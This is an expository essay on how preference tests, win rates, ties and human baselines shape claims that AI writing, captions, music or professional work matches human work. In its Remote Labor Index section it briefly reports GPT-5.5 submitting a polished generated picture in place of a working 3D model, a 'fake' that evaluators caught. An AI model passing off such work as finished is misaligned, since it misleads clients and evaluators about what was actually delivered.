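A reader who strongly prefers the human story already picks it nearly every time, so liking it even more can hardly change the win rate. In the researchers' version of the Bradley–Terry model, readers value each work between 0 and 1. In one setting, a reader who values two works at u and v picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−10(u − v))). Suppose that a tenth of readers value the human story at 1 and the AI story at 0, so they almost always choose the human story. The other nine-tenths value the human story at 0 and the AI story at 0.022, so they choose the AI story about 55.5% of the time. The overall win rate is about 50%, but the human story gives readers about five times as much value on average (0.1 against 0.02).

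This example is deliberately extreme, but Gölz and colleagues show that at this setting, any method that uses one choice per person will in some cases achieve only about a fifth of the best possible average value. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that two populations can produce identical win rates but different average values even when there are only two works to compare.

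*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only kind of evaluation based on preference data alone. An average difference needs a scale of points, which choices do not supply. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, researchers can calculate the average score from the win rate, so the distinction matters only when the model is wrong. Researchers who have only choices should therefore report a win rate and leave the size of the difference open. To estimate the size, they need to ask judges for ratings or graded comparisons.

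### What a result of 50% can mean

In Thurstone's formula, a win rate of 50% means that the two kinds of work are equal in quality, since Φ(0) is 0.5. In actual tests, several different situations produce the same win rate. The table shows how these situations would differ if a researcher collected more data.

| What lies behind the 50% | One judge sees the same pair again | One judge's choices over many pairs | Many judges on one pair |
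|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference: nobody sees a difference | The answer often changes | About half AI | An even split |
| Two camps: half the judges always prefer the AI work, half the human work | The same answer | All AI or all human | An even split |
| Uneven briefs: the AI work is clearly better on half the briefs and clearly worse on the rest | The same answer | About half AI | Everyone agrees |
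| Private tastes: each judge has firm favourites that others do not share | The same answer | About half AI | Roughly an even split |

These situations call for different decisions. If readers are indifferent, a magazine could switch to AI stories without anyone minding the prose. If they are split into two camps, the switch would disappoint half of them. If the preference depends on the brief, the magazine would do best to use AI for some subjects and people for others.

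Thurstone considered it safe to apply his law of comparative judgment to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the work. AI writing could easily cause such a split, between readers who have learned to dislike the patterns common in chatbot prose and readers who have never noticed them.

Agreement between judges identifies uneven briefs, but kappa is about zero in the other three situations. To find camps, researchers need several choices from each judge. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per judge cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but that two comparisons per judge can, under mild conditions. They also mention that response time can carry information about the strength of a preference. To separate indifference from private tastes, researchers must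 show a judge the same pair twice or let judges say they have no preference.

In one real example, general readers judged the prompted models on style, and AI's win rate was 51% with a kappa of 0.10. The low kappa makes uneven briefs an unlikely explanation for most of the result. The standard error makes two fixed camps of readers unlikely too. Chakrabarty and colleagues cluster judgements by reader, so the standard error grows when readers repeat themselves. It would have been about 0.075 if all the answers had been unrelated, and about 0.18 or more if every reader had stuck to one side. The reported figure is 0.083, so most readers must have chosen a mixture of human and AI excerpts.

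The remaining explanations are indifference and private tastes, which the study cannot separate because readers never saw the same pair twice. The written reasons don't distinguish them either, since readers had to give one for every choice, however slight their preference.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model both place works along a single line, so if one story is above a second, and the second is above a third, the first must be above the third. A group's choices can break this rule even when every member's choices follow it. Suppose readers compare a human story with stories by two AI models, X and Y, and fall into three equal groups.

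| Readers | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Human | X | Y |
| One third | X | Y | Human |
| One third | Y | Human | X |

The human story beats model X's with 67% of the votes, because two of the three groups rank it higher. X's story beats model Y's, and Y's beats the human story, both by the same margin. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle. Whether AI "beats the human" here depends on which model a researcher tests.

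A cycle also leads to wrong predictions about untested pairs. A researcher who tested each AI model only against the human story would find that X loses two to one and Y wins two to one. If the human story has a Bradley–Terry strength of 1, X's story has 0.5 and Y's has 2. Those strengths imply that Y's story will beat X's in 80% of comparisons, but it actually wins 33%.

A single reader's choices can form the same cycle if the three rows of the table are plot, style and character instead of groups of readers, and the reader always picks the story that is better on two of the three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a similar explanation for cycles in the forced choices of language models. A model's answers can look incoherent when they are a mixture of several consistent orderings.

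How often such cycles occur with creative work is hard to say. If three judges each ranked three stories at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Real judges share some of their tastes, which should make cycles rarer.

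*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in language models' scores on MMLU, a large exam that covers 57 subjects. It treated three measures of performance, such as speed or length of answer, as voters choosing the better model. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. A subject counted even if only one cycle appeared among many combinations of models and measures, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find when several qualities matter, but it is only weak evidence of how common they are.

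Every pair in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study contained one AI excerpt and one human excerpt, so the study could not have found a cycle. Their MFA writers chose fine-tuned AI over human imitations 58% of the time, and human imitations over prompted AI 73% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the writers would choose fine-tuned over prompted AI about 79% of the time. They probably would prefer fine-tuned AI, but the study did not test that comparison.

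## Which human standard does the AI work have to meet?

Suppose participants in a study prefer AI stories to human stories in 58% of comparisons. Someone might conclude that the AI stories in the test were better than the human ones, that AI now writes as well as some group of people, such as graduates of writing programmes, or that AI stories are good enough for some purpose, such as filling a magazine. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

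A preference test directly measures only how the AI stories compare with the particular human stories in the test. To extend the result to a group of writers, researchers need human stories that fairly represent what the group can do. A comparison alone also cannot settle whether the AI stories are good enough for a magazine, because judges could split 54 to 46 between two stories they disliked or two they admired. Thurstone's formula uses only the difference in quality between the two works, so raising or lowering both by the same amount leaves the win rate unchanged.

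### How the choice of human work changes the result

Readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study preferred fine-tuned AI's imitations of famous authors to those MFA writers produced for a short exercise that paid $75. This doesn't show that AI writes better than the MFA writers do in their own fiction, or that it matches the famous authors.

The New York Times quiz uses passages by Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel, but its standard may be lower than those names suggest because the passages are under 70 words long. Claude's 44% against Mantel is a result against one paragraph, which cannot show much of what people admire in *Wolf Hall*, such as the way its characters develop over hundreds of pages.

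The AI's win rate also depends on whether the human work is a writer's best or a typical effort. Suppose a writer and a model are equally good, so that the quality of their stories follows the same distribution, and judges always pick the better story. If each contributes one story, the AI's win rate is 50%. If the writer drafts four stories and submits the best, it falls to 20%, because the AI story has to be the best of five. If the researchers instead generate four AI stories and keep the best, it rises to 80%.

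Published human work has usually been through selection, since authors discard drafts and editors reject manuscripts. Most AI texts in these tests are first attempts, or close to it. One could argue for judging a model on the best of four drafts, because extra drafts cost almost nothing. That seems fair if the model, not a human editor, chooses the best one.

Some differences between human makers and AI don't appear in any single pair. *Design Creativity Bench* (October 2026), a test of interface design, measures both whether each design suits its brief and how much a model's designs vary across related briefs. The models generally produced appropriate designs, but even the most original, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.12 below the human reference on originality, and the most varied scored 0.27 below it on range. Astra had the narrowest range of any model. Its designs differed from other models' designs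 but resembled one another. A client who commissioned twenty designs from Astra would probably notice the resemblance, but a judge comparing one of them with one human design could not.

### The New Yorker caption contest

Researchers can compare AI work with human work at many levels of quality instead of choosing a single standard. The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest provides such a range. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015) describes how the editors publish a cartoon each week, ask readers for a funny caption, pick three finalists and let readers vote for the winner. Members of the public also rate the entries online as "Unfunny", "Somewhat Funny" or "Funny". According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, a contest attracts several thousand captions, and each receives between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings. Researchers can use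 these ratings to rank the human captions from funniest to least funny.

People have been entering machines in this contest for over a decade. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) lists several early attempts, including a simple statistical model that journalists at The Verge trained on past winners in 2015, and a 2022 collaboration between writers at The Pudding and GPT-3. The main graded comparison is *Humor in AI* (2024), in which Jifan Zhang and colleagues compared AI captions with human entries from several ranks and concluded that GPT-4 and Claude were still less funny than the top contestants. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the result is out of date, but the design is still useful.

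An invented example shows why. Suppose a contest has 5,000 entries whose latent quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a model's caption is 1 point better than the median entry. Thurstone's formula gives the AI caption's win rate against entries of different ranks. The middle column is for judges whose impressions of a caption each have a scatter of 1 point, and the last column is for less consistent judges, with a scatter of 2.

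| Human caption's rank out of 5,000 | AI win rate, consistent judges | AI win rate, less consistent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (the median) | 76% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 52% |
| 200 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 3% | 17% |

Depending on which human contestants serve as the baseline, a researcher could truthfully report that this model wins three times out of four or that it nearly always loses. The rank at which its win rate crosses 50%, about 800 here, is more informative. That rank is the same in both columns because inconsistent judges don't change the point where the AI and human captions are equal. A test with a single human baseline can't identify this rank, and its result depends on how consistent the judges are.

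A model can fall short of the top contestants and still be funnier than most of the people who enter. In a contest of this size, a caption ranked 1,000th is in the top fifth. The winning caption is the best of thousands of attempts by people who enjoy writing captions, and no single person, amateur or professional, could be expected to match it every week.

A graded baseline also lets researchers check the judges. If people cannot tell the best human captions from middling ones, their failure to separate AI captions from the best human ones means little. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) includes such a comparison, although it was designed to test how well AI judges jokes. Five experts on the contest picked the funnier caption in two pairs from each of 50 contests. One pair set the top-ranked caption against number 1,000, and the other number 30 against number 300. The experts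 agreed strongly with one another, and the most accurate was Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest. Chakrabarty and colleagues never paired two human excerpts, so their test cannot show whether the general readers would have preferred a strong one to a weak one.

*On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) used a different standard for AI captions. Twelve people rated captions from several AI methods from 1 ("Not Funny") to 5 ("Very Funny"), and any caption unrelated to the cartoon automatically got a 1. The best method averaged 3.51 on one set of cartoons and 3.38 on another, between "Moderately Funny" and "Funny". The next-best scores were 3.11 and 2.47. These ratings indicate how funny the captions were, which ranks alone don't. But the study compared AI methods with each other, so it doesn't show where a caption rated 3.5 would finish in the contest. Nobody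 seems to have repeated the ranked comparison with the models of late 2026.

Researchers could answer both questions with the contest's own data, because the ranks come from people's ratings of how funny the captions are. If an AI caption matched the entries ranked around 800, they could look up how many people had rated those entries funny.

### Professional work

Outside the arts, several organisations have tried to test AI against the standards of paid work, and some of their tasks are creative. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts from an industry compare an AI deliverable with a human professional's without being told which is which. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects in fields such as animation, graphic design and architecture. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design. Hong (2026) reports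 the latest round of these tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

| Test | Human standard | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional's version of the same task | An expert judges the AI work better or as good | 47.6% of tasks (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A paid freelancer's version of the same project | Evaluators judge the AI work at least as good | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
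| Epoch AI's work test | What Epoch expects of its employees | The work meets the full standard | No task, for any of six models (November 2026) |

Two tests can define "as good as a professional" in nearly the same words and still set different standards. In October 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in almost half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent managed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the first Remote Labor Index results. Both tests counted work as good as the human's as a success, so the treatment of ties doesn't explain the gap. The tasks probably explain most of it. Many of the freelance projects required a 3D model or a finished video, which were much harder for the AI systems of 2025 to produce than a written document. The GDPval score is a poor guide to current ability, because developers have long since replaced the models tested.

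#### GDPval and the value of a tie

GDPval's 47.6% combines wins and ties, so the experts still preferred the human deliverable in 52.4% of cases. Claude did particularly well on aesthetics, such as document formatting. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to estimate how much economic value AI produces. It credits AI work with the task's full dollar value if the work wins or ties, and with nothing if it loses. This treats the comparison as a measure of usefulness, which it may not be. A report slightly worse than an expert's may still be usable, and a report that ties is worth the full price only if the expert's report was. The judge was also an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human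 experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons checked.

#### The Remote Labor Index and the paying client

The index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That averages $600 a project. The human work took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. This is a much more demanding baseline than a 450-word imitation for $75.

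The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Early reports gave Fable 5 16.1%, probably because the evaluation was incomplete. 新智元 reports that American export controls interrupted it after 218 projects. 35 successes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so the evaluators seem to have finished the remaining 22 projects later.

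The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept Fable 5's work on any of these three projects as finished. In the first, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The second was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the newer models produced smoother movement that matched the voiceover better. The third was a bathroom redesign, for which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

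GPT-5.5's fake might well have won a forced choice between pictures of the bathroom. The evaluators caught it because they opened the project files, as a client would have to before building anything.

The index is meant to measure whether a paying client would accept the AI work, but it counts a success when evaluators judge that work at least as good as the freelancer's. These standards differ if the freelancer did more than the client needed, because a plainer AI version could be acceptable and still fail. The freelancer's work is a useful guide to what clients pay for, but a strict comparison with it may understate how much AI work they would accept.

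The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, whose errors show the difference between relative and absolute standards. The researchers adjusted the judge until its average score for older models was about right. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Yet it put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect). The judge could therefore have helped someone choose the better model, but it would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to hire one at all.

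#### Epoch's employee standard

Epoch judges the AI work by whether a manager would approve it, rather than by comparing it directly with human work. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, with about the same background information that a new employee would receive. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, one attempt per task and no human help.

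The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task that scores 65% has still failed, since Epoch would reject or revise the same work from a person. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph cluttered with information. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request.

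In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and again no model fully met the employee standard on any task. But Hong found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The same work can therefore pass or fail depending on whether Epoch holds it to the standard of an employee or a contractor.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task was a sensible way to keep the test informative, but the headline result that AI completed no tasks therefore leaves out one it could do.

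### Adding a threshold to a preference test

When a preference test lacks a threshold, the simplest remedy is to also ask judges whether each work would be acceptable for a stated purpose. In the invented example below, two magazines each ask their editors to compare 100 pairs of stories, and the editors at both choose the AI story 54 times.

| Which stories would the editor publish? | Magazine A | Magazine B |
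|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 3 |
| Only the AI story | 12 | 4 |
| Only the human story | 8 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 87 |
| AI win rate | 54% | 54% |

Magazine A's editors would publish 82 of the 100 AI stories, and magazine B's would publish 7. The win rate is identical because the editors still had to choose one story from every pair, including the 87 in which magazine B wanted neither. (A "both are bad" option would also reveal those 87 pairs, but it would not separate the other three rows.)

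The question put to judges has to name a specific purpose. "Is this story good?" leaves each judge to apply a private standard, whereas "Would you publish this in your next issue?" refers to a decision that editors actually make. But accepting a story in a test uses up no pages or budget. Editors would probably be stricter when filling a real issue, so acceptance rates from a test are likely to be too high. Most general readers have never had to decide whether to publish a story, so a question about their own behaviour, such as whether they would read to the end, suits them better.

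Researchers can also compare the AI work with reference works of known standing. For short fiction, these might be stories that a magazine rejected, stories that it published, and stories that won prizes. If AI stories usually beat the rejected ones and beat the published ones about half the time, that result is much more informative than a single win rate. Outsiders can also check the standard by reading the reference works themselves.

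Standing is an imperfect guide to quality. An editor may reject a fine story because the issue already has one about divorce, and a prize may reflect an author's reputation. A book's standing also doesn't extend to every paragraph in it. Readers of the newspaper quiz split evenly between Claude's passage and McCarthy's, which came from the widely admired *Blood Meridian*. Researchers therefore need several works at each level and should confirm in blind comparisons that judges prefer the higher levels. If they don't, there is no point in ranking the AI work against those levels for those judges.

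Researchers can fix the threshold before they see any results. Otherwise they can easily see a win rate of 47% and then decide that anything above 45% counts as human level. For a claim that two kinds of work are equal, the threshold is an equivalence margin. A threshold needs to specify how good each work must be and how often the AI must produce work that good. The Remote Labor Index specifies only the first, which is reasonable because how often the AI must succeed depends on how serious a failure would be.

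Someone who wants a birthday poem can throw away five bad ones in a minute, so one success in six may be enough. For a client who hires freelancers, whether that rate is enough depends on what each attempt costs. If AI completes 15.8% of projects and the average fee is $600, a client who always tries AI first saves about $95 a project in fees, assuming that cheap and expensive projects are equally likely to succeed. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. A client who spent that much would lose money overall, even before paying anyone to check the results. At $30 a project, the same success rate could save the client money.

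Fixing a threshold in advance stops researchers from moving it afterwards, but it doesn't make the threshold a good one. Epoch's standard suits Epoch, but another employer might accept a cluttered graph. A fixed threshold guarantees only that readers know what the AI work had to achieve and can disagree with that standard.

### Markets, where people can choose neither

Outside a forced-choice test, a person can reject both works, as when a listener who likes neither of two songs plays something else. According to figures from the streaming service Deezer, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

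Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If that share still held in October 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would have made up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

These figures don't show that the preference for AI work found in some blind tests disappears once people are free to choose. Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its algorithmic recommendations and keeps them out of its editorial playlists, so listeners are less likely to come across them. It has also labelled AI music since June 2025. In a survey that Deezer commissioned that year, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test with three songs, so most listeners probably would not recognise AI music without the labels. In the same survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music. Before the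 end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that removes AI tracks from search results.

The upload figures also cover only new tracks, while the streaming figures include decades of human hits. A new song by an unknown human band competes with those hits too, and may also get hardly any plays. Many AI tracks were probably never meant to please anyone, since Wendel describes fraud as the main reason for uploading them. Deezer's policies will change the figures further. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that the company planned to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months.

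In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), published in November, 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but according to Deezer's internal data, 57% of users had some. One AI track in a long playlist is enough to count, but many people still seem to have kept AI songs they were free to ignore. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI music is widespread and hard to notice.

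A fairer market test would compare new AI tracks with new tracks by unknown human musicians, with equal promotion and no labels showing which tracks are AI. It would exclude fraudulent plays and count how many listeners came back to each song. Deezer's published figures do not include that comparison.

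## What is lost when judges cannot answer "equal", "neither" or "slightly"?

ASTM, which publishes technical standards, accepts in its standard for preference tests that a judge who has to choose may pick at random. Firm preferences and random picks then count equally towards the win rate.

Suppose four judges all choose an AI story over a human one, for different reasons.

| What the judge thinks | What the judge would have answered | What the forced choice records |
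|---|---|---|
| The AI story is far better | AI, clearly | AI |
| The AI story has a small edge | AI, slightly | AI |
| There is no difference worth mentioning | Equal | AI |
| Both stories are bad, the AI one a little less so | Neither | AI |

Without "equal", judges can't report indifference, without "neither" they can't reject both works, and without "slightly" they can't show how strong their preference is. Adding one of these options doesn't make up for the lack of the others. If a test offers "equal" but not "neither", a judge will give the same answer for two stories they find equally excellent as for two they find equally unreadable.

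Researchers can also add a separate question to capture an answer that the forced choice leaves out. *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize*, a food study, had panellists rate each dish on a five-point scale of faces as well as choose between pairs, because they might have disliked both samples.

### Rejecting both works

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either of two answers, declare a tie, or press "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors rejected both answers in 17.0% of votes and declared a tie in 18.7%. Under forced choice, these votes, more than a third of the total, would have become wins for one model or the other.

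In the researchers' model of a vote, a visitor presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below that visitor's quality threshold. The button is therefore useful for judging whether work is good enough only if the threshold stays constant. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

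Among the 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A forced-choice test of those models would probably have produced much the same win rates each month, even as visitors grew steadily less satisfied with both answers.

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to rising standards, because people who kept voting became harsher and newcomers were harsher than earlier newcomers. The rise also appears for easy, single-question English prompts (1.30 points a month). But the public log contains no prompt text, so visitors may have started asking harder questions in ways the researchers could not measure.

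Someone who tests AI stories in 2026 therefore can't safely compare the share of "neither" answers with a figure from 2023. In the Arena data, when the researchers estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A literary test could do something similar by showing every new panel the same few human stories. If a new panel rejects those stories more often than the last panel did, the readers have changed.

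### Preferences between identical things

Food researchers have measured how often people state a preference between identical products. They serve two portions of the same product as though they were different (a "placebo pair") and offer a "no preference" answer. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) reports paired tests like this with more than 2,000 people. When the answer sheet for identical potato chips had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it, wherever it appeared on the sheet, and about 70% said they preferred one of the chips.

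Later experiments found similar behaviour with other foods.

| Experiment | Product and judges | Share stating a preference between identical samples |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Potato chips, one "no preference" option | About 70% |
| Jeon and colleagues | Potato chips, two or three "no preference" options | As low as about 40% |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* | Chips, orange juice and cookies | A majority |
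| Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests* | Grapefruit juice, 96 Americans | 76% |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | Grapefruit juice, 192 Japanese | 91% |

The most likely explanation is that people assume a researcher who asks which sample they prefer must have given them two different ones. Kim and colleagues treat the answers to a placebo pair as a measure of this assumption's effect. Asking people how much they liked each sample instead of which they preferred only slightly reduced false preferences. A few of these preferences may also have been real, since two chips from one bag can differ in salt, but that explanation works less well for juice.

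The table gives no universal rate of false preference because the rate depends on both the judges and the answer options. Americans chose "no preference" more than twice as often as Japanese participants did, and offering extra "no preference" options roughly doubled how often participants chose one. A researcher who wants the rate for a particular test has to measure it in that test.

People are also inconsistent when the samples do differ. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, asked 90 consumers to compare classic with lightly salted chips, and two fruit drinks with slightly different amounts of sugar. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any of the three kinds of test. Even people who gave consistent answers within one kind of test contradicted themselves in another. As a group, the consumers preferred the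 saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time, so the group results were more reliable than individual answers.

### Correcting a result with a placebo pair

A placebo pair shows how people answer when they have no reason to prefer either item. Researchers can compare the real result with that pattern instead of assuming that indifferent people would all choose "no preference".

Suppose 100 listeners compare an AI song with a human one, and another 100 hear the same recording twice under two labels.

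| Answer | AI song against human song | Same recording twice |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the AI song (or the first label) | 45 | 35 |
| Prefers the human song (or the second label) | 45 | 35 |
| No preference | 10 | 30 |

The win rate among people who named a favourite is 50% in both columns, and a forced-choice test would probably have produced a draw. But 90 people stated a preference between the two songs, compared with 70 for the placebo pair, where there was no difference. The extra 20 suggest that some listeners do care which song they hear, and that they divide evenly between the two. The comparison with the placebo pair distinguishes this divided preference from general indifference without asking anyone to judge the same songs twice.

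Researchers have proposed treating the placebo pattern for a type of product as a fixed norm and testing new results against it. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) show in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that this produces too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. In the example, treating the norm of 35, 35 and 30 as exact gives a chi-squared value (a measure of the mismatch between two sets of counts) of 19.0, while treating both columns as samples of 100 people gives 12.5. The difference between the columns is still statistically significant, but a smaller one might not be.

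Another approach uses the placebo pair to remove unreliable judges. In *The power of three*, Kalt describes a hypothetical cola test in which 70% of people have a real preference, and 60% of those prefer brand A. Another 20% choose by the order of tasting, and 10% state a preference even between identical samples. Both groups split evenly between the brands, so brand A gets 0.7 × 60 + 15 = 57% overall. Removing them restores the 60%. In a test of 200 people, this removes 60 people but increases statistical power, because the larger lead more than makes up for the smaller sample.

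*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) also describes using placebo pairs to identify people who avoid the "no preference" answer. But this could exclude many people. Kalt suggests that if at least 60% of a sample must be excluded, the difference between the products is probably too small to detect reliably. By that rule, the chip and juice experiments with a single "no preference" option would have failed on the placebo pairs alone. Someone who invents a preference between identical chips may also have a real preference between salted and unsalted chips.

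Placebo pairs work in taste tests because tasters can't see that two cups came from the same jug. They are hard to use with writing, because readers notice at once that two stories are identical. Researchers could instead show readers two different stories twice, some weeks apart, reversing the order the second time, and count how often their choice changes. This would probably understate how weak the preferences are, because readers who remember their first answer may repeat it. Placebo pairs suit music and abstract images better, because people may not be certain that they have heard or seen the same work twice.

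### Four counts from the same answers

Once judges can declare a tie, researchers have to decide how to handle it. Suppose 100 judges compare an AI story with a human one. 40 prefer the AI story, 30 prefer the human story, and 30 call them equal.

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Calculation | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40 / 70 | 57% |
| Split them evenly | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |
| Count them as "at least as good" | (40 + 30) / 100 | 70% |
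| Count only outright wins | 40 / 100 | 40% |

If judges prefer the AI story in 40% of comparisons, prefer the human story in 30%, and call the rest ties, a report can use the same answers to give the AI's result as 40% (wins only) or 70% (wins and ties). The 70% is accurate if it is described as the share of comparisons in which the AI story was at least as good as the human one. But the human story was also at least as good as the AI story in 60% of comparisons, so reporting only the 70% makes a modest lead look much larger. GDPval's 47.6% also combines wins and ties, so it isn't comparable to a forced-choice win rate of 47.6%.

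If the test had forced the 30 undecided judges to choose, AI's win rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%, and would have been about 55% if they had chosen at random.

Market researchers sometimes use a worse method and divide the undecided in proportion to everyone else. With 30 ties, that turns 40 and 30 into about 57 and 43. The percentages are the same as when the ties are dropped, but they appear to come from 100 opinions instead of 70. Baumgardner and Tatham, two market researchers, call this especially dangerous because it can make products seem different when they aren't. If the example is doubled to 200 judges (80 AI wins, 60 human wins and 60 ties), a standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.09 when the ties are dropped and 0.04 when they are divided proportionally. The p-value falls below the usual 0.05 threshold without any new evidence.

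Splitting the ties evenly has the opposite fault of making a real difference harder to detect. In this example, it gives a p-value of 0.16. Baumgardner and Tatham recommend a test that keeps all three answers, which in practice gives nearly the same result as dropping the ties. Dropping them is reasonable for deciding which story has more supporters, as long as the researcher also reports how many judges had no favourite, which here is nearly a third.

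### A model that includes ties

In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. If the AI story has strength x and the human story has strength y, then

P(AI wins) = x / (x + y + ν√(xy))

P(human wins) = y / (x + y + ν√(xy))

P(tie) = ν√(xy) / (x + y + ν√(xy))

The number ν (nu) describes how readily judges declare ties. When ν is 0, there are no ties and the model is the same as the original. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This makes ties most likely between evenly matched works, and Newman notes that the chance of a tie falls toward zero as the strengths move far apart.

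The 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties are enough to fit the model. If the human story's strength is set to 1, the AI story's strength is 40 / 30, or 1.33. Ties were as common as human wins, so ν√1.33 equals 1 and ν is 0.87. The three terms are therefore 1.33, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 3.33 gives the original 40%, 30% and 30%.

Once ν is known, the model can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Another AI story with strength 4 should beat the human story 59% of the time, lose 15% of the time and tie 26% of the time. Two stories of equal strength should tie 30% of the time, so in this model even a large difference in quality makes ties only a little less common.

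In Davidson's formula, the ratio of wins to losses is x / y, the ratio of the two works' strengths, however often judges declare ties. For a single pair of works, the formula therefore gives the same relative strength as dropping the ties. In a balanced tournament with many works, it ranks them in the same order as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). This is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win for each work.

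P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a different model in 1967. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), the model assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two competitors falls below the threshold at which it is noticeable. Fitted to the same 100 answers, this model estimates that the AI story is 1.25 times as strong as the human one, instead of 1.33. Both models reproduce the answers exactly, so the data cannot show which estimate is right.

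Both models also treat a tie as a sign that two works are close in quality. That assumption can be checked.

### Does a tie mean equal quality?

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena were more common between closely matched language models, which roughly fits the assumption in statistical models of ties. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% where neither model won more than 60% of those votes. Overall, the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's lead was −0.575.

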